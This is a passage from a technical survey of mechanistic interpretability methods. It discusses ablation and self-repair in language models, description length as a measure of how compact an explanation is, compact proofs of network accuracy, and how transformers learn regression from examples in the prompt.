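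The size of the removed piece can also decide the result. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks, including addition, in five language models. For each input they found the most important 10% of parts, and then removed the parts that were important for at least half of a task's inputs. They did this once with whole attention heads and MLP layers and once with single neurons:

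| | Heads and MLP layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of one input's important parts that belong to the task's common set (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost when removing a task's own set instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The models appear to use the same large components for every input, and even for every task, but hardly any of the neurons they use are common to all inputs of a task. Sharing large components is poor evidence for a shared algorithm, because an MLP layer can hold thousands of unrelated rules. The lack of shared neurons is also poor evidence against one, because a single procedure can use different neurons for different values, as the carrying machine uses different digit sums.

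### Which inputs fail, and with what answers

The average drop in accuracy is therefore a weak guide to whether a network uses a general algorithm. Removing 180 band rules from the heuristic machine makes 4,500 sums fail, exactly as many as removing the carry from the carrying machine. But without the band rules, the failures fall in 5 × 5 blocks of neighbouring sums, while without the carry, every sum whose last digits add up to 10 or more fails. On the sums that fail, the heuristic machine's answer could be any with the right last digit, while the carrying machine's answer is always exactly 10 too low.

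As with ordinary errors, a test is more informative if it is based on a prediction of which inputs will fail and what answers the network will give for them. Nikankin and colleagues' first knock-out tests only which inputs fail, by comparing prompts that fit a heuristic with prompts that don't.

*Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) studies small transformers trained to add, and argues that the last MLP adds the carried 1. To check this, it removes the MLP and compares the accuracy on different kinds of sums with what a machine unable to carry would achieve. It also adds the missing 1 to the network's answer by hand to see whether that makes the answer correct. These checks distinguish a specific failure to carry from a general loss of accuracy. In some networks with other settings, removing the whole MLP reduced accuracy on every kind of sum, so the test could not isolate the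 carry without looking at smaller groups of neurons.

The wrong answers can be very specific. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) describes networks that look up a value by its key, which is given either literally or in a code that the network has to decode. Removing one attention head made a network decode keys that were not in code. On 93% of those inputs it gave exactly the wrong answer that this mistake would produce, and it still answered 96% of the coded inputs correctly. Removing the MLP in the same layer as well made the network do the opposite and take 98% of the coded keys literally. An accuracy score would not have shown that the two failures were opposites.

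However, if removing a part harms only some tasks, that does not prove the part is specialised for them. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated a processor from an early games console and removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games they tried. The remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. These transistors carry out simple general functions, such as adding bits, that some games need and others don't, so it would be misleading to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". A rule such as "fails whenever the program adds two bits that are both 1" would be more informative than "fails on Donkey Kong", because someone could test it on a fourth game.

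Removing parts in pairs helps show how they work together. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three arrangements. If two connections are both necessary, removing one does as much harm as removing both. If they are interchangeable copies, removing one does almost nothing. If their contributions add up, removing both does clearly more harm than removing one. The paper reports all three patterns in GPT-2 small.

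Counting only correct answers can hide these differences. In the heuristic machine, each of the two rules for 47 + 38 adds one point to 85, so the total falls from two to one when one rule is removed and to zero when both are. But removing either rule is enough to make the answer wrong, so a count of correct answers makes the rules look like necessary steps of one procedure.

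## Self-repair and redundancy as confounds in ablation tests

Ablation can also make an essential part look unimportant. In many language models, removing one part changes the output of later parts in a way that often makes up for much of the damage, an effect called self-repair. A network that uses a general algorithm can therefore lose as little performance from an ablation as one that uses a collection of heuristics.

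### What an ablation measures

Each part of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so researchers can calculate how much it contributes directly to the logit of the correct answer. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compare this direct effect with the result of ablating the part:

measured drop = direct effect − what later parts give back

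If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts have given back 0.3.

Three imaginary networks show why a single ablation can mislead:

- In the spare-copy network, one part works out the answer and adds 3.0 to its logit. A second part can do the same job, but it stays silent unless the first is completely missing, when it adds 2.7.
- In the rule network, ten separate heuristics each add 0.3.
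- In the counterweight network, one part adds 3.0, and a later part always writes −0.9 times as much, which is −2.7.

Removing the main part of the first or third network lowers the logit by 0.3, and so does removing one rule from the second. Someone who saw only these results might conclude that all three networks combine many weak heuristics. In the counterweight network, 0.3 is a fair measure of what the main part adds overall, and the part's direct effect of 3.0 is misleading.

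### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The first well-known case came from indirect object identification, the task of choosing between two names. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found three attention heads in GPT-2 small, called "name movers", that copy the right name to the output. When they removed all three at once to check for others, the right name's lead over the wrong one fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

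The eight heads with the largest effect are called backup name movers. Before the name movers were removed, only four of these eight behaved much like name movers. Two copied both names equally, and the other two mostly copied the wrong name. So a backup head need not be an exact copy of the head it replaces.

Some of the repair came from heads that had been lowering the logit of the right answer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied two "negative" heads that lower the logit of a word when earlier parts of the network predict it and it has already appeared in the text. Without the name movers, these heads have less to suppress, which accounted for 39% of the self-repair. The same ablation also triggered a second kind of compensation, in which the backup heads pay more attention to a name when the name movers are no longer copying it.

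### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a person plays, and replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. They compared each layer's direct effect on the top answer with the drop the replacement caused.

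In most layers, the drop was smaller than the direct effect. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. They named this the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

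Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 learned to compensate for ablated components because it was trained with dropout. But Chinchilla also compensates and was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

### Normalisation and opposing neurons

Rushing and Nanda tested single attention heads on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens per model. They found self-repair in several model families and traced part of it to layer normalisation, a step that divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the network divides by less and everything that remains gets larger. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, and no later part reacts, the correct logit changes by

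(S/S′ − 1) × original logit − (S/S′) × direct effect

With an original logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio of 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's effect, even though no later component has taken over its function. By a rough estimate, normalisation offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

Another part of the repair came from small sets of MLP neurons that had been counteracting the head's output and did so less when the head was ablated. In Llama-7B, at least one of the layer's 11,008 neurons made up for 10% or more of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases, but different neurons did this on different prompts.

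The amount of repair also varied widely from token to token, and removing a helpful head sometimes improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single clear explanation.

### Every ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that later parts of the intact network already respond to earlier ones by a fixed amount, and that ablation only makes this response visible. The apparent noise in self-repair could then come partly from the ablations, which disturb the signal by a different amount on each prompt.

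In one experiment, four models, one each from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, judged whether statements were true or false. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, called the "core", accounted for just over half of the total effect on the verdict.

Let *a* be a core neuron's activation on one statement and *a*′ its activation on the partner. Their midpoint is *m* = (*a* + *a*′)/2 and their difference is Δ = *a*′ − *a*. Setting the neuron to a value *v* then gives a dose of

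λ = 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint between its values on the two statements, so it no longer distinguishes them, and a dose of −1 sets it to its value on the partner statement.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on a false one. A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, −1 replaces it with the activation from the other statement, and 0, the midpoint, removes the signal. Setting the activation to zero on the true statement is a dose of −3, so the neuron signals "false" three times as strongly as it does on the false statement. On the false statement, zero is a dose of +3, which strengthens the correct signal. Mean ablation, which replaces the activation with an average, comes closer to a dose of 0, but only on average. When Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses for one name mover in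 GPT-2 small, mean ablation gave a dose outside the range from −1 to 1 for 40% of prompt pairs.

To measure a later part's contribution E at a given dose, they replaced its activation with its value on the partner statement, where the core received the same dose, and recorded how much of the right verdict's lead disappeared. The result was close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the part contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. They call a part a counterweight if its γ is negative and a relay if its γ is positive.

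For one Gemma neuron on true statements, own is −0.33 and γ is −0.73, so its contribution is −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 at dose 0 and +0.40 at dose −1. The intact neuron pushes against the correct verdict, and an ablation that landed at dose 0 would weaken that push. The resulting 0.73 rise in its contribution could be mistaken for a reaction to the damage.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later directions, mostly single neurons, chosen because their output weights raise or lower the scores of words such as "true" and "wrong". For 68 of them, γ was reliably different from zero; 52 of these were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at doses 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at ½ and −½, with a median error of about 9% of each direction's range. A direction that switched on only below some dose would have produced a step instead of a line.

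They repeated the test on GPT-2 small, with two of the name movers as the core. Of the ten heads in later layers of the known circuit, seven followed the law, all with a negative γ. Five of those seven were backup name movers. The strongest response came from one of the negative heads, with a γ of −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the next strongest.

#### What the straight lines establish

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven model families, each layer's output tended to partly oppose the previous layer's output during normal use, with nothing ablated. When the researchers scaled the earlier layer's output up or down, the opposition changed almost in proportion. GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, so the pattern does not explain GPT-2's backup heads.

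The dose account rests mainly on one true-or-false task with a one-word answer. It covers only doses from −1 to 1, since the responses level off beyond that range. Within that range, a slightly curved line predicted the held-out doses better than the straight one, so the linear law is an approximation. The data points are averages over roughly 480 to 600 prompt pairs per model, so they could look smooth even if a part switched on at a different dose for each prompt.

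The label "counterweight" can also cover parts that never oppose the answer. A spare copy with own = 1 and γ = −1 would count as one, though it would contribute nothing in the intact network and 1 at dose 0. The third name mover in GPT-2 also has a negative γ, even though it copies the right name. The results are good evidence that later parts already depend on the core in the intact network, but they don't show that every such part works against the core.

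### Telling copies, rules and counterweights apart

Other experiments give different results on the three imaginary networks. In the table, the "second part" is the spare copy, another rule or the counterweight, depending on the network, and the numbers are changes in the correct logit. Freezing a part means holding its output at the value it had before the ablation.

| Experiment | Spare copy | Ten rules | Counterweight |
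|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the first part | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Remove the second part | 0 | −0.3 | +2.7 |
| Remove both | −3.0 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Remove the first, freeze the second | −3.0 | −0.3 | −3.0 |
| Halve the first part's output | −1.5 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

Removing the components together distinguishes all three cases. Freezing later components at their original activations shows whether they are compensating, but it gives the same result for a backup as for a component that normally counteracts the ablated one. Halving the ablated component's output identifies a backup that switches on all at once, but a backup that fills in gradually would look like a counteracting component.

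*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports versions of these experiments on GPT-2 small. Removing the three name movers lowered the correct name's lead from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing the backup heads after removing the name movers lowered the lead by a further 0.57. Removing both groups did 1.9 times as much damage as the two separate removals added together, whereas the ratio would be about 1 for independent rules.

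The backup heads contributed 0.57 in the intact model, so they were already helping with the task, although Gong and colleagues call them dormant. These heads also responded more strongly as the researchers removed more of the name movers. GPT-2 therefore seems to have overlapping heads that share the task, along with negative heads that counteract them. Neither feature fits a collection of many unrelated rules.

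The arithmetic knock-outs in Llama3-8B caused only partial damage. This may be because the heuristics overlap, because later layers compensated, or both. Repeating the knock-outs with later layers frozen would help separate these explanations.

### Finding the parts that compensate

Joint removal works best when researchers already know which parts to remove together. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, but that already makes 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Gong and colleagues avoid this search by starting from a known set of parts and giving every other head a score:

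score = effect of removing the head after the known set is gone − effect of removing it from the intact network

A backup should score high because it matters more once the known parts are missing. With the name movers as the known set, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based only on the intact network. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the method no longer found the backups, so its scores depended on which heads were missing and not just on the disturbance. Freezing the normalisation step raised the 94% to 98%, which suggests that rescaling had not created the signal. Across four kinds of heads, though, the scores agreed only weakly with direct measurements of repair (average rank correlation 0.12).

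Activation patching can miss backups for the same reason as ablation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) summarises how the results depend on the direction of the patch. If several steps all have to work, putting wrong values into a good run finds every step, while restoring right values in a bad run finds only the last. If parallel copies can each do the job, restoring right values finds every copy, while putting in wrong values can miss them.

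Always using the second direction doesn't fix this. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the second direction removes a term that hides the backup heads, but gives scores near zero to heads that matter only when others are active. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation between the two directions' rankings of heads on the name task was only 0.15. A large disagreement between the directions is a sign that single-part scores may be misleading.

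Faster methods estimate a patch's effect from gradients, but they can miss a component whose positive and negative effects cancel. *AtP** (2024) reduces this problem by randomly leaving out some of the gradient's paths, so the effects no longer cancel exactly.

A search for backups does not always find one. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes removing the circuits that four models use to distinguish living from non-living things, then repeating the search on what remained. The second search found almost nothing. This is evidence against another compact circuit of the same kind, but the search could have missed a backup that is spread over many connections or appears only on other prompts.

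### Whether the backup computes the same thing

Even if one part of a network can replace another, the two may use different methods. For example, memorised sums could give the right answers on common inputs when a carrying algorithm is removed, and removing both would still show that their functions overlap.

Rushing and Nanda report some evidence that the backup heads in GPT-2 share the name movers' function. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began copying names. The backup heads also sometimes copy names in ordinary text when no heads have been ablated.

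Combining removal with an interchange intervention would be a stricter test. Suppose two parts of a network that adds numbers might both compute the carry. A researcher could disable the first part and then swap the second part's value between sums. If the second part holds the carry, the swaps should change the answers as predicted for every kind of sum. If they do so only for some sums, the second part is more likely to be a heuristic that covers those sums.

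## The length of an explanation compared with the inputs it covers

Pîslar and colleagues' combined models can cover more inputs by including more hypotheses, so an explanation deserves more credit if it is short compared with the inputs it covers. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in counting a pattern as real if some description of it is shorter than a full list of the data and predicts the data clearly better than chance.

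### Bits for the rule and bits for the exceptions

Minimum description length (MDL) turns this idea into a number. In the version that Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, use, a hypothesis H about data D has the score

|H| + |D:H|

where |H| is the number of bits it takes to write down the hypothesis, and |D:H| is the number it takes to write down the data with the hypothesis's help. If the hypothesis predicts every answer with certainty, the second term is zero.

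The carrying machine has a list of 100 digit sums, each between 0 and 18. Each sum takes 5 bits, so the list takes 500 bits, and the carry rule adds a few dozen more. Leaving out the carry rule shortens the hypothesis but makes it wrong on 4,500 of the 10,000 two-digit sums. Each exception takes 14 bits for the input and 8 for the answer, so a plain list of the exceptions takes 99,000 bits, more than the 80,000 bits of the complete lookup table.

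Abudy and colleagues used the MDL score to select small recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and predict the next. One task used strings of *a*s followed by equally many *b*s. They started from a network that solved the task exactly, made random changes and kept the best results. With the MDL score, the network stayed at 139 bits. When they selected only for fit to the training strings, with a limit on network size, it grew to 430 bits. The extra 291 bits shortened the description of the training strings by only 44 bits, and the network's score on test strings became 13% worse than the best possible.

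An exact rule doesn't always have the lowest total, however. On a small fragment of English, the MDL search cut a hand-built network from 870 bits to 414, and the smaller network fitted the training strings equally well. But it assigned zero probability to at least one correct continuation in the test set. A simplification that is rarely wrong on the training data can shorten the network by more bits than it adds to the encoding of that data.

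### How the length grows

The three adding machines differ most in how their descriptions grow. In this table, each band rule stores the lowest of its nine possible answers, and each last-digit rule stores one digit.

| Numbers below | Lookup table | Heuristic machine | Carrying machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 bits | 420 bits | just over 500 bits |
| 100 | 80,000 | 3,600 | just over 500 |
| 1,000 | 11 million | 440,000 | just over 500 |
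| 10,000 | 1.5 billion | 60 million | just over 500 |

For numbers below N, the table needs N² entries and the heuristic machine needs (N/5)² band rules. The heuristic machine's description soon becomes about 25 times shorter than the table's, but both keep growing in proportion to N². The carrying machine's description hardly grows, because the machine repeats the same step for each column. A comparison at only one size can therefore mislead, since for numbers below 10 the heuristic machine has the shortest description and the carrying machine has the longest.

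Errors complicate the comparison. Suppose a network carries correctly but gets a random 1% of sums wrong. Listing these exceptions takes 2,200 bits for numbers below 100. For numbers below 1,000, there are 10,000 exceptions of 31 bits each, or 310,000 bits, which is not far from the heuristic machine's total. The network's total grows faster than N², although its rule has not changed. Reporting the lengths of the rule and the exceptions separately avoids mistaking this growth for a growing list of rules.

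### Turning an explanation into a proof

A short explanation may still be wrong about the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) consider an explanation's length and also check the explanation by using it to prove that the network is accurate.

The adding machines show why this can work. Proving that the lookup table is always right means checking all 10,000 entries. For the heuristic machine, checking 500 rules and proving that two answers can never tie is enough. For the carrying machine, checking 100 digit sums and the carry rule is enough, and these checks also cover longer numbers.

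For a trained network, the procedure has five steps:

1. Study the weights and form an explanation of how the network works.
2. Write a program that takes the weights and returns a number *b*, using the explanation to avoid running the network on every input.
3. Prove that, for any weights, *b* is never higher than the true accuracy. Where the explanation leaves something open, the program assumes the value that does the most harm.
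4. Run the program on the actual weights. The mathematical argument and the record of this run together prove that the accuracy is at least *b*.
5. Compare the cost of the proof, in arithmetic operations, with its tightness, which is *b* divided by the true accuracy.

A wrong explanation can lower the guarantee but cannot make it false.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The networks were trained from different random seeds, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it and copies what it attends to, so the largest number has the most influence on the output.

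The brute-force proof runs the model on all 16.8 million possible sequences. Another proof takes less computation by using the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. Roughly speaking, a mixture of smaller numbers can interfere with the correct answer no more than the worst of them would alone, so the proof only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. Proofs that take even less computation check only two numbers at a time. They use more of the explanation, for example that attention to a number depends on its size and hardly at all on which number comes last.

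| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Two numbers at a time | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Two numbers at a time, cruder worst cases | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The team tried 102 strategies and found a clear trade-off, with shorter proofs giving weaker guarantees. The last column shows what they call unexplained dimensionality, the number of values a proof must read directly from the network, assuming the proof's explanation is right. Brute force treats the network as a black box with 64⁴ inputs and 64 logits for each, which makes 2³⁰ values. Proofs that left less unexplained tended to be shorter.

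The last two rows differ only in how they add up worst cases. The cruder version lets the same number take different values in different parts of a sum, which no real input can do. Ruling out some of these impossible cases doubled the guarantee, so a low guarantee can result from a loose proof rather than a poor explanation. The guarantee also depends on how well the explanation fits the network. For the same amount of computation, it tended to be higher for networks in which attention depended more purely on a number's size.

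Gross and colleagues also trained networks on longer lists, which shows how the cost grows with the domain:

| Numbers in the list | Operations, brute force | Operations, up to three different numbers | Accuracy guaranteed by the cheaper proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2⁴⁷ | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| 5 | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ | 94.1% |
| 10 | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ | 91.4% |
| 20 | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ | 88.4% |

For 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computing as training GPT-3, while the more efficient proof took less than two minutes. Part of this reduction comes from the architecture, because the averaging argument holds for any one-layer transformer of this kind, whatever it has learned.

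### When small errors accumulate

The attention pattern in these networks comes from multiplying several weight matrices. Replacing the whole product with a much simpler matrix causes only a small error. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. The accuracy they could guarantee then fell to a trivial level.

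Deeper networks make this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) bounds the error layer by layer. If a layer can magnify a difference in its input by at most a factor K, and the explanation of that layer adds an error of up to δ, then

error after the layer ≤ K × error before the layer + δ

With K = 2 and δ = 0.01, the bound after ten layers is 10.23, about a thousand times the error from one layer. In practice, the errors may largely cancel, but a proof can use this only if someone can explain why they cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation.

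The 2026 paper also shows how, in principle, to build a proof from a crosscoder instead of writing each one by hand. A crosscoder is a trained dictionary of features that reconstructs a network's activations at many layers at once. One source of error is that several features act on the same neuron. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the strongest feature acting on a neuron accounted for an average of 30% of the total strength of the features acting on it. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on the other features raised this share to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction. The resulting bounds can be informative for a single MLP layer but still guarantee nothing for a whole model.

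### A dispute over group multiplication

Proofs of this kind helped clarify a dispute over small networks that learn group multiplication. One such group, S₅, consists of the 120 ways of reordering five objects. The network receives one of 14,400 ordered pairs of reorderings and must output the single reordering that has the same effect as carrying out both.

According to *A Toy Model of Universality*, the networks represent each reordering *a* by a matrix ρ(*a*), multiply the two matrices, and compare the product with each possible answer *c*. The logit of *c* is the sum of the diagonal entries of

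ρ(*a*) ρ(*b*) ρ(*c*⁻¹)

where *c*⁻¹ is the reordering that undoes *c*. This sum is highest for the correct answer. The circle method for modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations. In one network, two families of matrices explained 84.8% of the variation in the 120 logits.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found no evidence that it multiplied matrices, apart from one trivial case. In their account, neurons detect things such as whether the fifth card ends up first. This happens only if the first reordering moves the fifth card to the position whose card the second reordering puts first.

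In their example, the neuron assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five positions. It adds the value for one reordering and subtracts the value for the other, so the total is zero exactly when the positions match. Neurons of this type output zero for negative totals, so detecting every mismatch requires a second neuron with the signs reversed. Twenty-five such facts identify every reordering. The reorderings that share a fact form a set called a coset.

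To test this account, Stander and colleagues changed parts of 128 networks. Swapping the weights for the two inputs cut accuracy to 1%. Flipping the sign of one input's contribution cut it to 0%, while flipping both left it at 100%. They also let the neurons output the absolute value of their totals, so that one neuron could detect every mismatch. This lowered the average loss from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, which they say the matrix account does not predict. They argued that most of the evidence for the matrix account fitted the coset account equally well.

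These interventions did not settle the matter, because Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated them on a network that could not be using the coset method and got results that pointed in the same direction. They then compared explanations by the accuracy they could prove from each. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates the smallest lead that the right answer has over the other answers. It then calculates how far the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is larger than this difference, the real network must be right on that input.

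Proofs based on the coset explanation gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy for all 100 networks trained on S₅. Proofs based on Wu and colleagues' own explanation gave an average lower bound of 50.4%. They took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The bound was close to 100% for roughly half the networks and 0% for most of the others. On inspection, 45% of the networks did not fit the explanation, and the average bound for the remaining 55% was 91.7%.

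Their explanation combines the two earlier ones. The neurons' weights come from matrices that act on a small set of vectors, and each reordering permutes the vectors in that set. For S₅, the simplest set contains five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The idealised network is so symmetrical that running it on one input is enough to check every input. The explanation also shows why networks in the earlier work learned one family of 4 × 4 matrices much more often than another of the same size. A complete circuit takes at least 25 neurons for the more common family and 100 for the other.

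The 0% guarantee does not refute the coset explanation, because every network that Wu and colleagues examined has the pattern the explanation describes. They acknowledge that they may have been too pessimistic when translating the explanation into a proof. But they also note that the explanation is incomplete. For example, it requires a neuron's total to be zero when a fact is true but doesn't specify how far from zero the total should be when the fact is false. In all three accounts, the neurons follow the same steps on every input. Each account therefore describes an algorithm, and the dispute was about which one the networks had learned.

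In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied two-layer networks that square each neuron's total and train on every pair. They proved that, in an idealised model of training, each neuron almost surely ends up using a single family of matrices, in a form that a pair of vectors can describe. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' formula, but the theorem does not require the vectors to come from a small set.

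### Complexity measured from the weights

A network's complexity can also be estimated without an explanation of how it works. Like a model with too few parameters, a network whose weights compress to fewer bits than a lookup table needs cannot be storing that table. Larger compressed weights don't prove that it is storing the table, since they may also contain noise and spare copies. The magnitude of the weights doesn't measure how much they store either. Abudy and colleagues point out that a small weight can carry a lot of information in its digits, and that a single weight could in principle encode a whole data set.

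The local learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed. It measures how precisely the weights have to be set. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near the trained ones whose loss is at most ε above the minimum. For small ε, and ignoring logarithmic factors,

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

where λ is the coefficient. Singling out a region of this volume takes about −log₂ V(ε) bits, so making ε four times smaller costs another 2λ bits. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², both weights matter and λ is 1. If the loss is w₁², the other weight can take any value and λ is ½. A network with millions of weights can therefore have a short description in this sense if most changes to its weights make no difference.

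A single complexity measurement cannot identify an algorithm, because different algorithms can be equally complex. The measurement also depends on the task distribution, since inputs that never occur don't constrain the weights. Comparing networks trained on larger and larger numbers would be more informative, though even a general algorithm's complexity might grow. A network with a separate token for each of N numbers has to store a code for each one, so the complexity of the circle method grows roughly in proportion to N, while that of a table of sums grows as N².

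Other methods divide the weights into components. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) observes that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network can be perfectly accurate and still needlessly long. The method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) looks for simple components such that the network needs only a few of them for each input. The paper calls the length of these components only a proxy for the length of the computation. For example, a looped network can use the same few weights for hundreds of steps.

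### Languages, mechanisms and missing concepts

The length of any description depends on the language. Abudy and colleagues write weights as fractions, so 0.1 is short (1/10) and 0.02234 is long (1117/50,000). In ordinary binary notation, 0.1 has no exact form. A lookup table of sums would take one word to describe in a language that had a word for the whole table. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, therefore define length relative to a background theory. They add that counting an explanation's parts, counting its bits and finding the shortest program for it may rank explanations differently. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers don't share a formal definition of a mechanistic description. They therefore have no standard language for measuring length.

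By a theorem about program length, switching between two general-purpose programming languages lengthens the shortest description by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between them. That amount can change which of two descriptions is shorter at a single value of N. But if the shortest description stays near 500 bits in one language as N grows, it cannot grow as N² in the other. The shortest program may still be of little use to a person. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) notes that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power and so model people poorly.

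A more serious objection is that a short description need not match the mechanism. The lookup table's entries, like the heuristic machine's band rules, all follow from one short recipe that the machine never carries out. The 80,000 bits are the length of a description that follows the machine's own parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make a similar point with a zip file, which is shorter than the original but not obviously easier to understand. They require an explanation to match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. Compact proofs answer part of this objection, because nobody can certify the table without reading its entries, however short the recipe for them. But a proof certifies only accuracy, so it can use any valid shortcut, even one that has little to do with how the network reaches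 its answers.

A long description may also mean that researchers lack the right concept. Zhong and colleagues described the MLP in some modular addition networks by going through every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) criticises this as no compression at all, and instead treats the neurons as approximating an integral, much as thin strips approximate the area under a curve. According to Wu and colleagues, this makes it possible to bound the error in linear time. Similarly, a different explanation of the group networks raised the guarantee from 0% to nearly 100% for about half of them, although their weights stayed the same.

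Finding a short explanation proves that one exists, but no general procedure can prove that an explanation is the shortest possible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability depends on what they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms in networks that generalise. If this conjecture is false for some network, that network could run a single general procedure that people can describe only as a long list of rules.

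## Whether transformers that learn regression from a prompt run a known learning algorithm

During in-context learning, a network picks up a task from examples in the prompt while its weights stay fixed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an overview of deep learning theory, calls linear regression a useful test case because the statistically natural answers are known. The procedures a network might run also have short, known descriptions, so researchers can write down the rival algorithms first and then check which one the network resembles.

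### A hidden rule in the prompt

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a 12-layer transformer on prompts that each use a hidden list *w* of 20 random weights. Each input *x* is a list of 20 random numbers, and its answer is *w*·*x*, the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀. The prompt contains several inputs with their answers, followed by a new input, the query, whose answer the network has to predict. Each of the roughly 32 million training prompts used a new *w*.

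Garg and colleagues scale the error so that always answering 0 gives an error of 1. The network's error was 0.02 with 20 examples, which is just enough to work out *w* exactly, and 0.0006 with 40.

The network could not have done this by finding a similar rule from its training. Even the best match among 32 million stored rules would give an error of about 0.2. A network trained on only 10,000 different rules was similarly accurate, although the best match among those would give an error of about 0.5.

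### Five candidate solvers

Let X be a matrix with one example input per row, *y* the list of answers, and S = XᵀX. Each candidate algorithm estimates the hidden weights as ŵ and predicts ŵ·*x* for the query *x*.

- Least squares minimises the squared error on the examples: ŵ = S⁻¹Xᵀ*y*. If there are too few examples to determine *w*, the usual choice is the shortest ŵ that fits.
- Ridge regression also penalises large weights: ŵ = (S + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ*y*, where I is the identity matrix. If the answers contain noise with variance σ² and the hidden weights have variance τ², the best choice is λ = σ²/τ².
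- Gradient descent starts at ŵ = 0 and repeats ŵ ← ŵ − η(Sŵ − Xᵀ*y*), where η is the step size.
- Newton's iteration improves an estimate M of S⁻¹ by repeating M ← 2M − MSM, and then uses ŵ = MXᵀ*y*.
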